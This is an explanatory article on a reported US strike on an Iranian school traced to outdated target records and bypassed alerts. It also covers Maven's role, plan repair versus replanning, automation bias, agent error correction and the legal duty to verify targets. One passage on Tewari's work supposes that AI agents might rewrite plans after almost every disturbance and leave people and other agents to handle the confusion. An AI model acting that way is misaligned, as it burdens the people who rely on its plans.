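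The remark stayed there for nearly seven years. Analysts reviewed the site several more times, according to an earlier Los Angeles Times report, but nobody corrected the entry. If they started from the main database, they would have seen the old classification and no sign that a colleague had questioned it. Repeated reviews add little when every reviewer starts with the same mistake.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* partly defends these reviewers, on the grounds that people with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. The 2018 image weakens this defence because, although a naval base can have a football pitch, the painted walls and playground markings should have raised doubts even without an older picture.

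In March, two people who had heard the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, had worked out the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the DIA, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Precise missiles make this kind of error worse. Better guidance would only have put the Tomahawks closer to the centre of the school, because they hit the place the planners had chosen.

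### Warnings that commanders set aside

The military knew that many of its records were old. Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old, according to CNN's July report, as relayed by Aydogan. Analysts had been updating records before the war, but they started with mobile and higher-threat sites and had not finished when the strikes began.

The platform the military uses to develop targets also had built-in alerts that prompted users to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that three people told CNN senior commanders bypassed these alerts. Two of them said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. By this account, bypassing the alerts contributed directly to the strike on the school.

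Despite these alerts, a commander could approve a target without the extra check. According to Harici, a senior officer had to approve each addition to a strike list. The value of that approval depends on whether the officer read the alert for Minab and accepted the risk, or waived the alerts for a whole list at once.

If many of the opening targets had ten-year-old records, an age-based alert would have flagged many of them. An airfield unchanged since 2012 would have had the same alert as the school. False alerts can easily outnumber true ones, as the earlier arithmetic shows, so a commander couldn't tell from the alert alone which record was dangerous. The analyst's 2019 remark could have helped because it was about this particular site, but it was in a different system.

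Time for finalising targets was short partly because the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the final days of February, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. US forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, aiming to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond.

That is a serious reason for speed when the target is a missile launcher that could fire or move, but a much weaker one when the target is a building whose record hadn't been checked for years. Commanders may have wanted to hit the IRGC's navy before its personnel left their bases, but they could still have struck the buildings with recent records first.

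### What Maven did with the record

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs in one program that commanders use to plan and coordinate operations. At Centcom, it sits between incoming intelligence and the later stages of review. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them.

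Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, which includes checking how each one fits the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's review. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the number of targets on the first day at ten times what was possible before Maven.

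The Minab site entered Maven with its old classification. IRGC naval sites were high on Centcom's list, and this one was among the targets recommended for the first day. The recommendation was reasonable given the record, and a better ranking program would probably have made it too, because the mistake was in the data.

Reports differ on the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Defense One (2026) describes it as one component of the Maven system. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in selecting targets. The database had classified the site as military long before Centcom used the model, so The Decoder's report, even if correct, doesn't show that Claude mistook a school for a base.

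### How the different accounts fit together

News reports differ on who or what was to blame. CNN's sources blamed senior commanders for bypassing alerts. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Semafor's sources blamed humans, not AI. Palantir told Bloomberg that others were responsible for the data and for spotting faulty intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error.

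The CNN and Bloomberg accounts can both be true if they concern different systems, or different people at different stages. Otherwise they seem to conflict, because nobody should have been waiting for a warning if the software had already warned the military.

| System or stage | What should have happened | What reportedly happened | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool where the analyst logged remarks in 2019 | The remark reaches the main database | The two were not connected | Los Angeles Times; Aydogan |
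| DIA target database | An analyst corrects the entry | The site stayed listed as an IRGC facility | Los Angeles Times; KSL |
| Target-development platform | Staff verify old records after an alert | Senior commanders bypassed the alerts | Cohen; Aydogan |
| Maven | Staff check the intelligence behind its recommendations | Some expected the software to find old data | Los Angeles Times |
| Review by civilian-harm staff | Specialists look for civilians near the target | Nobody from the team reviewed the site | Los Angeles Times |

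Every row depends on unnamed officials.

One plausible explanation is that a commander approved the site despite the alert, and the approved list then reached other staff without the warning. Those staff would have seen only an approved target. If they believed that Maven checked for outdated intelligence, they would have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was current.

The lack of a flag on a record was reassuring only if the software would have flagged a problem. If the software wasn't checking, the lack of a flag didn't make the record any less likely to be wrong.

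The alerts may also have been visible somewhere in Maven, which was built to combine data from other systems. If so, the two accounts would have to describe different people, some who saw the alerts and overrode them and others who never saw them.

Semafor's sources and Bloomberg's officials may not disagree much, because an officer who trusts software to do a check it doesn't do has made a human mistake about AI. Bloomberg's officials could not explain why staff had expected Maven to do the check.

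Palantir's statement may be correct about its contracts. Two people familiar with the contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data fed into Maven, but that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. Several former senior military officials now work for Palantir, including some with high-level clearances at Centcom's headquarters, where they work to keep the software running. They were well placed to hear what the staff expected of the software, although this doesn't prove that they knew.

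All these sources have an interest in the answer. Officers can protect themselves by blaming the software, and Palantir can protect its business by blaming the data. The Pentagon's report could settle some of this, since the investigators interviewed service members who took part.

### The review that never took place

A team that specialised in preventing civilian harm might have caught the error without the database. The Biden administration had built up these teams after a misidentification led to a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Their work included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, assessing who might be there and suggesting ways to strike it at lower risk.

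Hegseth's cuts left fewer than 20 people across several of these teams and reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one. Nobody from the Centcom team reviewed the Minab site before the strike, although such reviews had become routine, if not mandatory. Officials involved in the investigation attributed the lack of a review partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations.

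Bloomberg's account leaves open whether a review would have raised questions about the site. It might have, because reviewers can map the schools and clinics around a target without relying on the military's own list. The school operated openly, and Semafor notes that a fair amount of public information placed a school there. But one person could not have reviewed more than 1,000 targets in a few days. Even a team of ten would have had to review about 100 each or concentrate on sites in towns.

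### What investigators have found

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The military assesses the results of a strike in up to three stages, and according to Cohen, the first two were complete within a week. They indicated that an American strike had hit the school. The New York Times reported the preliminary finding on 11 March.

That month, Hegseth announced a command investigation led by a general from outside Centcom, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. The investigator submitted an initial report in April, but Centcom has held on to it. A US official told Cohen that the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved many layers of potential mistakes.

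The third stage of the assessment, in which DIA analysts normally review all relevant imagery and other intelligence, had not started by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. A US official replied that the command investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two couldn't run at the same time, but one of the sources disagreed.

Cohen's sources also said that Centcom had "locked down" what service members told investigators, letting only a handful of officers see it. This information could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran avoid similar mistakes. If the sources are right, Centcom repeated one of the faults that led to the strike, because people who needed correct information couldn't get it from the part of the organisation that had it.

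In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the US midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. There was no sign of a release by late November. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. However, the Pentagon says the investigation is still under way, so the 30 days might not start for some time.

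On 17 September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission rejected the possibility that the missiles hit the school by accident during the attack on the base next door. This finding fits the outdated record, since planners who believed the school was a naval building would have aimed at it deliberately.

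The UN mission concluded that the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. This conclusion didn't require finding that anyone knew the building was a school. The mission judged the failure to update intelligence and confirm the target to be more than negligence. If CNN's sources are right about the bypassed alerts, commanders had been warned that the intelligence needed checking, which supports the mission's view.

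According to the UN report, as covered by Reuters, the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but didn't verify it adequately. If so, planners may have combined a recent report about a person with an old record of a building. The recent report could then have made the whole target look well supported, although it contained nothing new about how the building was used. This doesn't fit easily with the other accounts, including that of officials cited by Bloomberg, who described a site that became a target because of its classification. The claim about the commander needs confirmation before it can replace that explanation.

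Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's findings are not binding. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights". President Trump had at first suggested that Iran was responsible. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that a conclusive report could exist. In November, Iran said it had begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries.

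### How far AI was responsible

None of these accounts includes evidence that an AI system identified the school as a base. The database entry was older than the use of Maven in this war, and it stayed outdated because people failed to correct it. Militaries have made the same kind of mistake without modern AI. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that none of the databases used to check the target had the embassy's correct location.

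AI probably still increased the danger. Maven sped up the production of target lists, which helped the military strike far more sites on the first day than staff could otherwise have prepared. If CSIS's tenfold estimate is right, planners would have prepared about 100 targets without Maven. The Minab site might still have been among them, since IRGC naval sites were a priority, but staff could have spent about ten times as long on each target. The military could also have used the time Maven saved to check more records, but Bloomberg's account suggests it used the time mainly to meet the administration's demand for a larger attack.

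The evidence for overreliance is less certain because it comes from officials who described what "some" personnel expected, without saying how many. Even if nobody had trusted Maven, the old record and the bypassed alerts would still have existed. More sceptical staff might have asked for another check, but they would have needed time to do it and a commander willing to wait.

Woodcock and Dorsey think the question of whether an AI system misidentified the school is too narrow, and the broader evidence supports them. Even a system that makes no classification errors can help turn an old mistake into an attack if its users assume from its output that somebody has checked the data.

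### The tool that Palantir added afterwards

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it and for inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. The account is encouraging, but it comes from one unnamed person and doesn't include how many anomalies the functions caught, how many were real, or how many errors the software missed.

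Whether such a tool would have saved the school depends on what it could read. The clues were in at least three places:

- satellite images from different years, which showed the new walls and entrances
- public information, which identified a school on the site
- the analyst's remarks from 2019, in a system with no connection to the main database

A program that could read only the main database would have found an old entry and nothing to contradict it. With access to the images, it could have detected the walls, although image recognition is not reliable enough to replace an analyst. An Air Force targeting program was once about 25% accurate in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, according to Air Force Times. The general who described the result attributed it to training on the wrong data.

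The new functions also depend on someone acting on their warnings. Before the strike, the target-development platform could only show commanders that a record was old. A warning that a wall now separates the building from the base, and that there is a playground outside, would be much harder to dismiss. But a commander under the same pressure could still approve the target unless the rules required somebody to resolve the warning first.

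## What should happen once a plan is flagged as outdated?

Before the strike on Minab, commanders reportedly received warnings about old intelligence and continued. A planner can respond to such a warning in six ways: continue, verify the warning, repair the plan, replan from the current state, fall back on an alternative prepared earlier, or stop.

Suppose the 12:30 message about the empty depot never reached the convoy. At 15:10, just after the trucks have crossed the bridge, headquarters radios that the depot has probably run out of fuel. The trucks are 20 minutes from the depot and 70 minutes from base, and they have enough fuel for 90 minutes of driving. The town is two hours beyond the depot.

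| Response | What happens | Arrival in town | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The convoy drives to the depot and hopes to refuel | 18:00 if the warning is wrong | If the depot is empty, the trucks can't go on or return |
| Verify | The convoy radios the depot | 18:00 if the depot has fuel | Nobody answers in time |
| Repair | The convoy keeps its route, and base sends a fuel truck to the depot | 19:20 | The bridge may not bear a loaded fuel truck |
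| Replan | The convoy returns to base, refuels and takes the new ford | 18:50 | Other units don't expect trucks on that road |
| Fall back | The convoy refuels at an engineers' camp that agreed to keep fuel for it | 18:25 | The agreement may be out of date too |
| Stop | The convoy waits beside the bridge | Unknown | An adversary may find it there |

The convoy can return to base only if it turns round by 15:20, when it will be 80 minutes from base with 80 minutes of fuel left. A radio call to the depot takes two minutes, so it makes sense to check first. If the depot is empty or doesn't answer, the engineers' camp is the best choice, provided somebody calls the camp too. Without a prepared alternative, the convoy has to choose between repairing its plan and making a new one.

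Waiting until the trucks reached the depot would make it impossible for them to return. In simulated logistics tasks, White (2017) compared agents that maintained their plans before a failure with agents that reacted afterwards. Acting early had a significant benefit when a failure was likely to do serious damage.

### Repair or replan?

Most of an outdated plan is still intact, but repairing it is no easier than planning afresh in the worst case, as Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*.

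They treat planning as the yes-or-no question of whether any sequence of the available actions leads from the initial state to the goal. In their version of repair, there is also an old plan and a number *k*, and the question is whether some solution keeps at least *k* of the old steps. If *k* is zero, any solution will do, so the repair question is the same as the planning question. A method that could quickly solve every repair problem could therefore quickly solve every planning problem.

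Repairing a plan can be harder than making a new one. Nebel and Koehler found problems for which a program can quickly determine whether a plan exists, but no known method can always quickly determine whether there is a plan that keeps *k* of the old steps. The program also has to choose which steps to keep, and for a 20-step plan there are about a million possible selections. The result holds even if the old and new problems differ by a single fact, such as whether the depot has fuel.

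These are worst cases, and the extra difficulty comes from requiring the program to keep as many old steps as possible. A program that reuses whatever fits may still be faster than one that starts again. Nebel and Koehler recommend requiring a program to keep the old steps only when keeping them matters for its own sake.

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues compared plan repair with replanning in *Plan stability* (2006). Their repair program, based on the existing planner LPG, produced plans more efficiently than replanning did and kept them closer to the originals. They call this closeness "stability", a term borrowed from control theory, according to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025).

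*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) cites other researchers' tests in which repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0%. Sometimes only 15–20% of the old plan survived replanning. Repair's advantage grew with the size of the problem.

A newer comparison, *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar difference in stability but little difference in success. It made flights, hotels or attractions unavailable in 700 travel itineraries. One booking failed in 500 of them, and two or three failed at once in the other 200. Of the 500 single-failure cases, 125 were impossible to fix, and the right answer was to report that no fix existed.

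The replanning system used a language model to extract the traveller's requirements, then a logic solver to build a new itinerary. The repair program, which used no language model, organised the trip as a hierarchy of tasks. It first tried replacing a small part of the itinerary, then a larger part if that failed. In the third system, a language model edited the itinerary directly.

| Method | Success, one failure | Success, several failures | Old plan kept, one failure | Old plan kept, several failures |
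|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning, with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 93.0% | 65% | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 89.0% | 93% | 87% |
| Direct editing, with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 75.5% | 92% | 87% |

The last two columns cover only successful revisions. The difference between 97.0% and 96.8% is a single case. With the other two language models, replanning succeeded less often than repair in both sets of cases. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between repairing and replanning.

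Yuan and colleagues didn't design the replanning system to preserve old bookings, so a system designed to do so would probably keep more of them. The repair program typically took about two seconds when several bookings had failed, but it reached its five-minute limit in 12 of the 200 cases. At 15:10 the convoy could wait that long, but it would have only ten minutes to decide.

### When other units have acted on the old plan

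The convoy would reach the town 30 minutes sooner with the new plan than with the repaired one. But guards are waiting at the bridge, soldiers in the town will open a gap in a minefield on the main road at 18:00, and an artillery battery has orders to treat vehicles on the ford road as hostile. These units need to know only about a delay and a fuel truck if the convoy follows the repaired plan. If it follows the new one and the battery misses a message, the battery could fire on its own side's trucks.

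Tewari includes this cost in the choice. Let *D* be the number of actions that appear in either the old or the revised plan but not in both, and let σ be the cost that each changed action imposes on everyone else. If both revisions take equally long to produce, repair is better when

σ·(*D*_new − *D*_repaired) > loss from using the repaired plan

The repaired plan drops one remaining step (refuelling from the depot) and adds two (sending the fuel truck and refuelling from it), so its *D* is 3. The new plan drops both remaining steps and adds four (return, refuel at base, cross the ford, deliver by the other road), so its *D* is 6. The repaired plan is 30 minutes slower than the new one but changes three fewer actions, so it is the better choice if each changed action disrupts other units by the equivalent of more than ten minutes' delay.

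If nobody else relies on a plan, σ is zero. If replanning also takes no effort, the planner has no reason to keep an old plan. Tewari expects language models to push agents towards this situation as planning takes less effort. Agents may then rewrite their plans after almost every disturbance, leaving people and other agents to deal with the confusion. The suggested remedy is to measure how much each revision changes the plan and count that change against the revision.

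The argument is mathematical, and its numerical tests check the mathematics rather than real operations. An organisation would have to set σ itself. The argument still explains why a plan that looks better on paper can be worse for everyone who has to follow it.

A plan's structure also affects how much of it needs revising. If each of 30 steps depends on the one before, a failure at a random step puts 15.5 steps in doubt on average, including the one that failed. If the plan is three independent chains of ten steps, the average is 5.5. A plan for three small convoys with separate fuel supplies would therefore be easier to repair than a plan for one large convoy, though it would need more guards.

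### Flags and gates

When the detector raises an alarm, a flag gives the user a warning they can override, while a gate blocks the action until somebody has verified the data again. Neither helps with an error that the detector misses.

The detector described earlier caught 45 of the 50 wrong records but also flagged 95 correct ones. If hurried staff override half of its flags without checking, about 28 wrong records get through, including the five it missed. With a gate, only those five get through, but the 95 correct records have to wait for an analyst.

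| Detector's mistake | Cost with a flag | Cost with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Time spent on the warning, and less attention to later ones | A sound plan waits |
| Missed error | The outdated plan proceeds | The outdated plan proceeds |

A flag is usually enough when an action is easy to reverse or the people taking it bear the risk themselves. For example, a convoy commander who distrusts a fuel warning can send one truck ahead to look. A gate, which blocks the action until someone checks the data, makes more sense for a strike on a building whose use nobody has checked for ten years. The harm is irreversible, the people inside have no say, and there is time to check because the building won't move.

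When the target is a missile launcher about to fire, blocking a flagged plan with no option to override could get people killed. The person who approves the override shouldn't be the one under pressure to produce targets. Requiring a senior commander's approval isn't enough, since senior commanders reportedly bypassed the alerts before Minab. A legal adviser or civilian-harm specialist outside the targeting team could approve the override together with the commander.

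The written reason should name the assumption and the date somebody last observed it. It should also list the checks staff tried, explain why waiting would do more harm, and set a time when the override ends. "Expediency" would not be enough. Each target needs its own entry, and the entry has to stay with the target so that later staff don't mistake an exception for a completed check. If staff can fill in the form for a whole list with one click, the gate slows them down but is as easy to ignore as a flag.

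### When stopping is dangerous

A gate also relies on waiting being safe. The convoy can't safely stop halfway across a weakened bridge, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. During the Amazon outage, a rule that withheld servers with expired leases kept healthy machines out of use. Planners should therefore treat stopping as an action with its own preconditions. Before the trucks leave, planners can check whether each stage of the route has a hidden place to park and whether the trucks will have enough fuel to start again.

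An agent that has lost contact with its operators can't ask for verification, request an override or learn that somebody has cancelled its mission.

Operators have to decide in advance what an agent may do alone when it loses contact with them, and for how long. For example, a supply robot could continue along a road it can see, park at an agreed place after an hour without contact, and return after three hours. It should not take an irreversible step that depends on a fact only its operators could have updated.

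The fallback can fail for the same reason as the original plan. Many small drones fly back to their launch point when they lose their radio link, but they usually need satellite navigation to find it. An adversary who is jamming the radio link may also be jamming satellite navigation.

The 2012 version of the US directive on autonomy in weapons required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not select and engage new targets by themselves if communications failed. This doesn't deal with outdated plans, because a weapon could still attack a target that an operator had already selected, such as a building that has since become a school.

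### Why people carry on

People sometimes continue with a plan because they assume a computer would have warned them of any problem. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer that usually announced when they needed to act. These students responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without the computer responded to 97% of the same events. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, the students using it followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed it was wrong.

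The students' missed events resemble the mistake some officers may have made with Maven. Students in a simulation have less training and less at stake, so the percentages probably don't apply to officers. Language models may make the problem worse. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes a January 2026 Wharton business school study in which users relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

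Pilots also continue with failing plans when no computer is advising them. In 1999, Rhoda and Pawlak of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared flight tracks with weather radar around Dallas. Pilots flew through the storm rather than around it in about two-thirds of roughly 2,000 encounters. They were more likely to do so near the airport, when running late, or when following another aircraft.

People who stick to an outdated plan seem to do so at least partly because they misread the situation. In 2002, Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare tested pilots on a simulated flight in which the weather worsened either early or late. Pilots who met bad weather early flew longer into it and judged the conditions more favourably than those who met it late. The late group should have flown longer if the main reason for continuing was not wanting to waste the effort already made. If misreading is part of the problem,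 a warning should show what has changed, because the age of a report alone won't correct the mistake.

### When to interrupt an agent

An agent that makes a mistake may fix it without help, and an interruption could get in the way. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 records of language-model agents using websites and desktop software. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. The agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors found, or 52%.

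| Measure | Desktop and browser tasks | Web-only tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 1,202 | 201 |
| Share corrected without help | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Median steps to correct an error | 2 | 3 |
| Longest correction | 78 steps | 48 steps |

The medians include only errors that the agents eventually corrected. Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6% of its errors in the first group of tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9%, so current models may need less help.

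Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they corrected every error. When they corrected only some errors, they completed 18.0%, which was no better than the 20.6% they completed when they corrected none. These figures don't prove that the corrections caused the success, because easier tasks may produce errors that are easier to fix.

Duan and colleagues also built a program that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will correct it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it identified 64% of the errors that the agent never corrected. When it predicted that an error would remain, it was right 72% of the time. A supervisor who interrupted the agent whenever the program predicted a lasting error would miss about a third of those errors, and more than a quarter of the interruptions would be unnecessary. The researchers didn't interrupt any agents, so the study doesn't show whether doing so would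 have helped.

Waiting two or three steps is reasonable if the agent is clicking through a website and can go back, but not if the next step sends a payment or takes a truck past its last chance to return. Most of these errors were also the agent's own slips, such as typing in the wrong box. An outdated fact from a trusted database gives the agent much less reason to look for a mistake.

### The duty to verify and call off an attack

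For military attacks, whether to continue or stop is partly a legal question. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. It also requires them to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

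The United States and Iran signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Similar duties still bind them through customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law. In a 2005 study, the International Committee of the Red Cross listed both duties as customary, but its wording for the second is slightly weaker, requiring each side to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. The US government has disputed the study's methods, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions in planning and conducting attacks.

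"Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Commanders facing an incoming missile can't check as much as those who have had days to prepare a strike on a fixed building. An alert that a record is ten years old wouldn't require cancellation by itself, because it doesn't make it apparent that the target is civilian. A recent image of a playground could trigger that second duty. But the alert does show that verification is incomplete, and commanders would find it hard to argue that a check was impossible if nobody tried it.

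The duties continue after a commander has approved an attack. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that a September 2026 hearing before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US Congress opened with an example from Iraq. In 2004, two men celebrating their brother's wedding were firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk. Squad leader Nick Ellison made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire.

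The law doesn't explicitly limit where the military may use AI in choosing targets, but commanders remain responsible for the decision (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions". That addresses who is responsible, but Article 57 also concerns what those humans did to check.

### Faster review and human judgement

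At the hearing, Steven Feldstein argued that AI isn't the source of every problem. It can help staff verify intelligence and detect changes in images, which is a good reason to use it on old target records. If software collected the latest images and public information for each flagged record, it might cut a 20-minute review to five minutes. The 140 flags from the earlier example would then take about 12 hours instead of 47.

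The objection is that AI can also produce targets faster than people can verify them. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. The person who gives final approval may lack the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told the commission. She called for tests under realistic time pressure, including tests of whether operators can interrupt a system and trace its decisions.

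Both arguments can be right because they concern different uses of AI. If AI makes review four times faster but produces ten times as many targets, each target still gets less checking than before. A gate would prevent this by limiting approvals to the number of targets that staff have verified.

Feldstein also wants the Pentagon to collect data on whether AI-assisted systems identified their targets correctly and whether their errors contributed to civilian deaths. That data would help settle the disagreement, but the Pentagon now has less capacity to collect it. In May, the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the department's civilian-harm programme had lost staff and that funding for its data platform had ended, according to Military Times.
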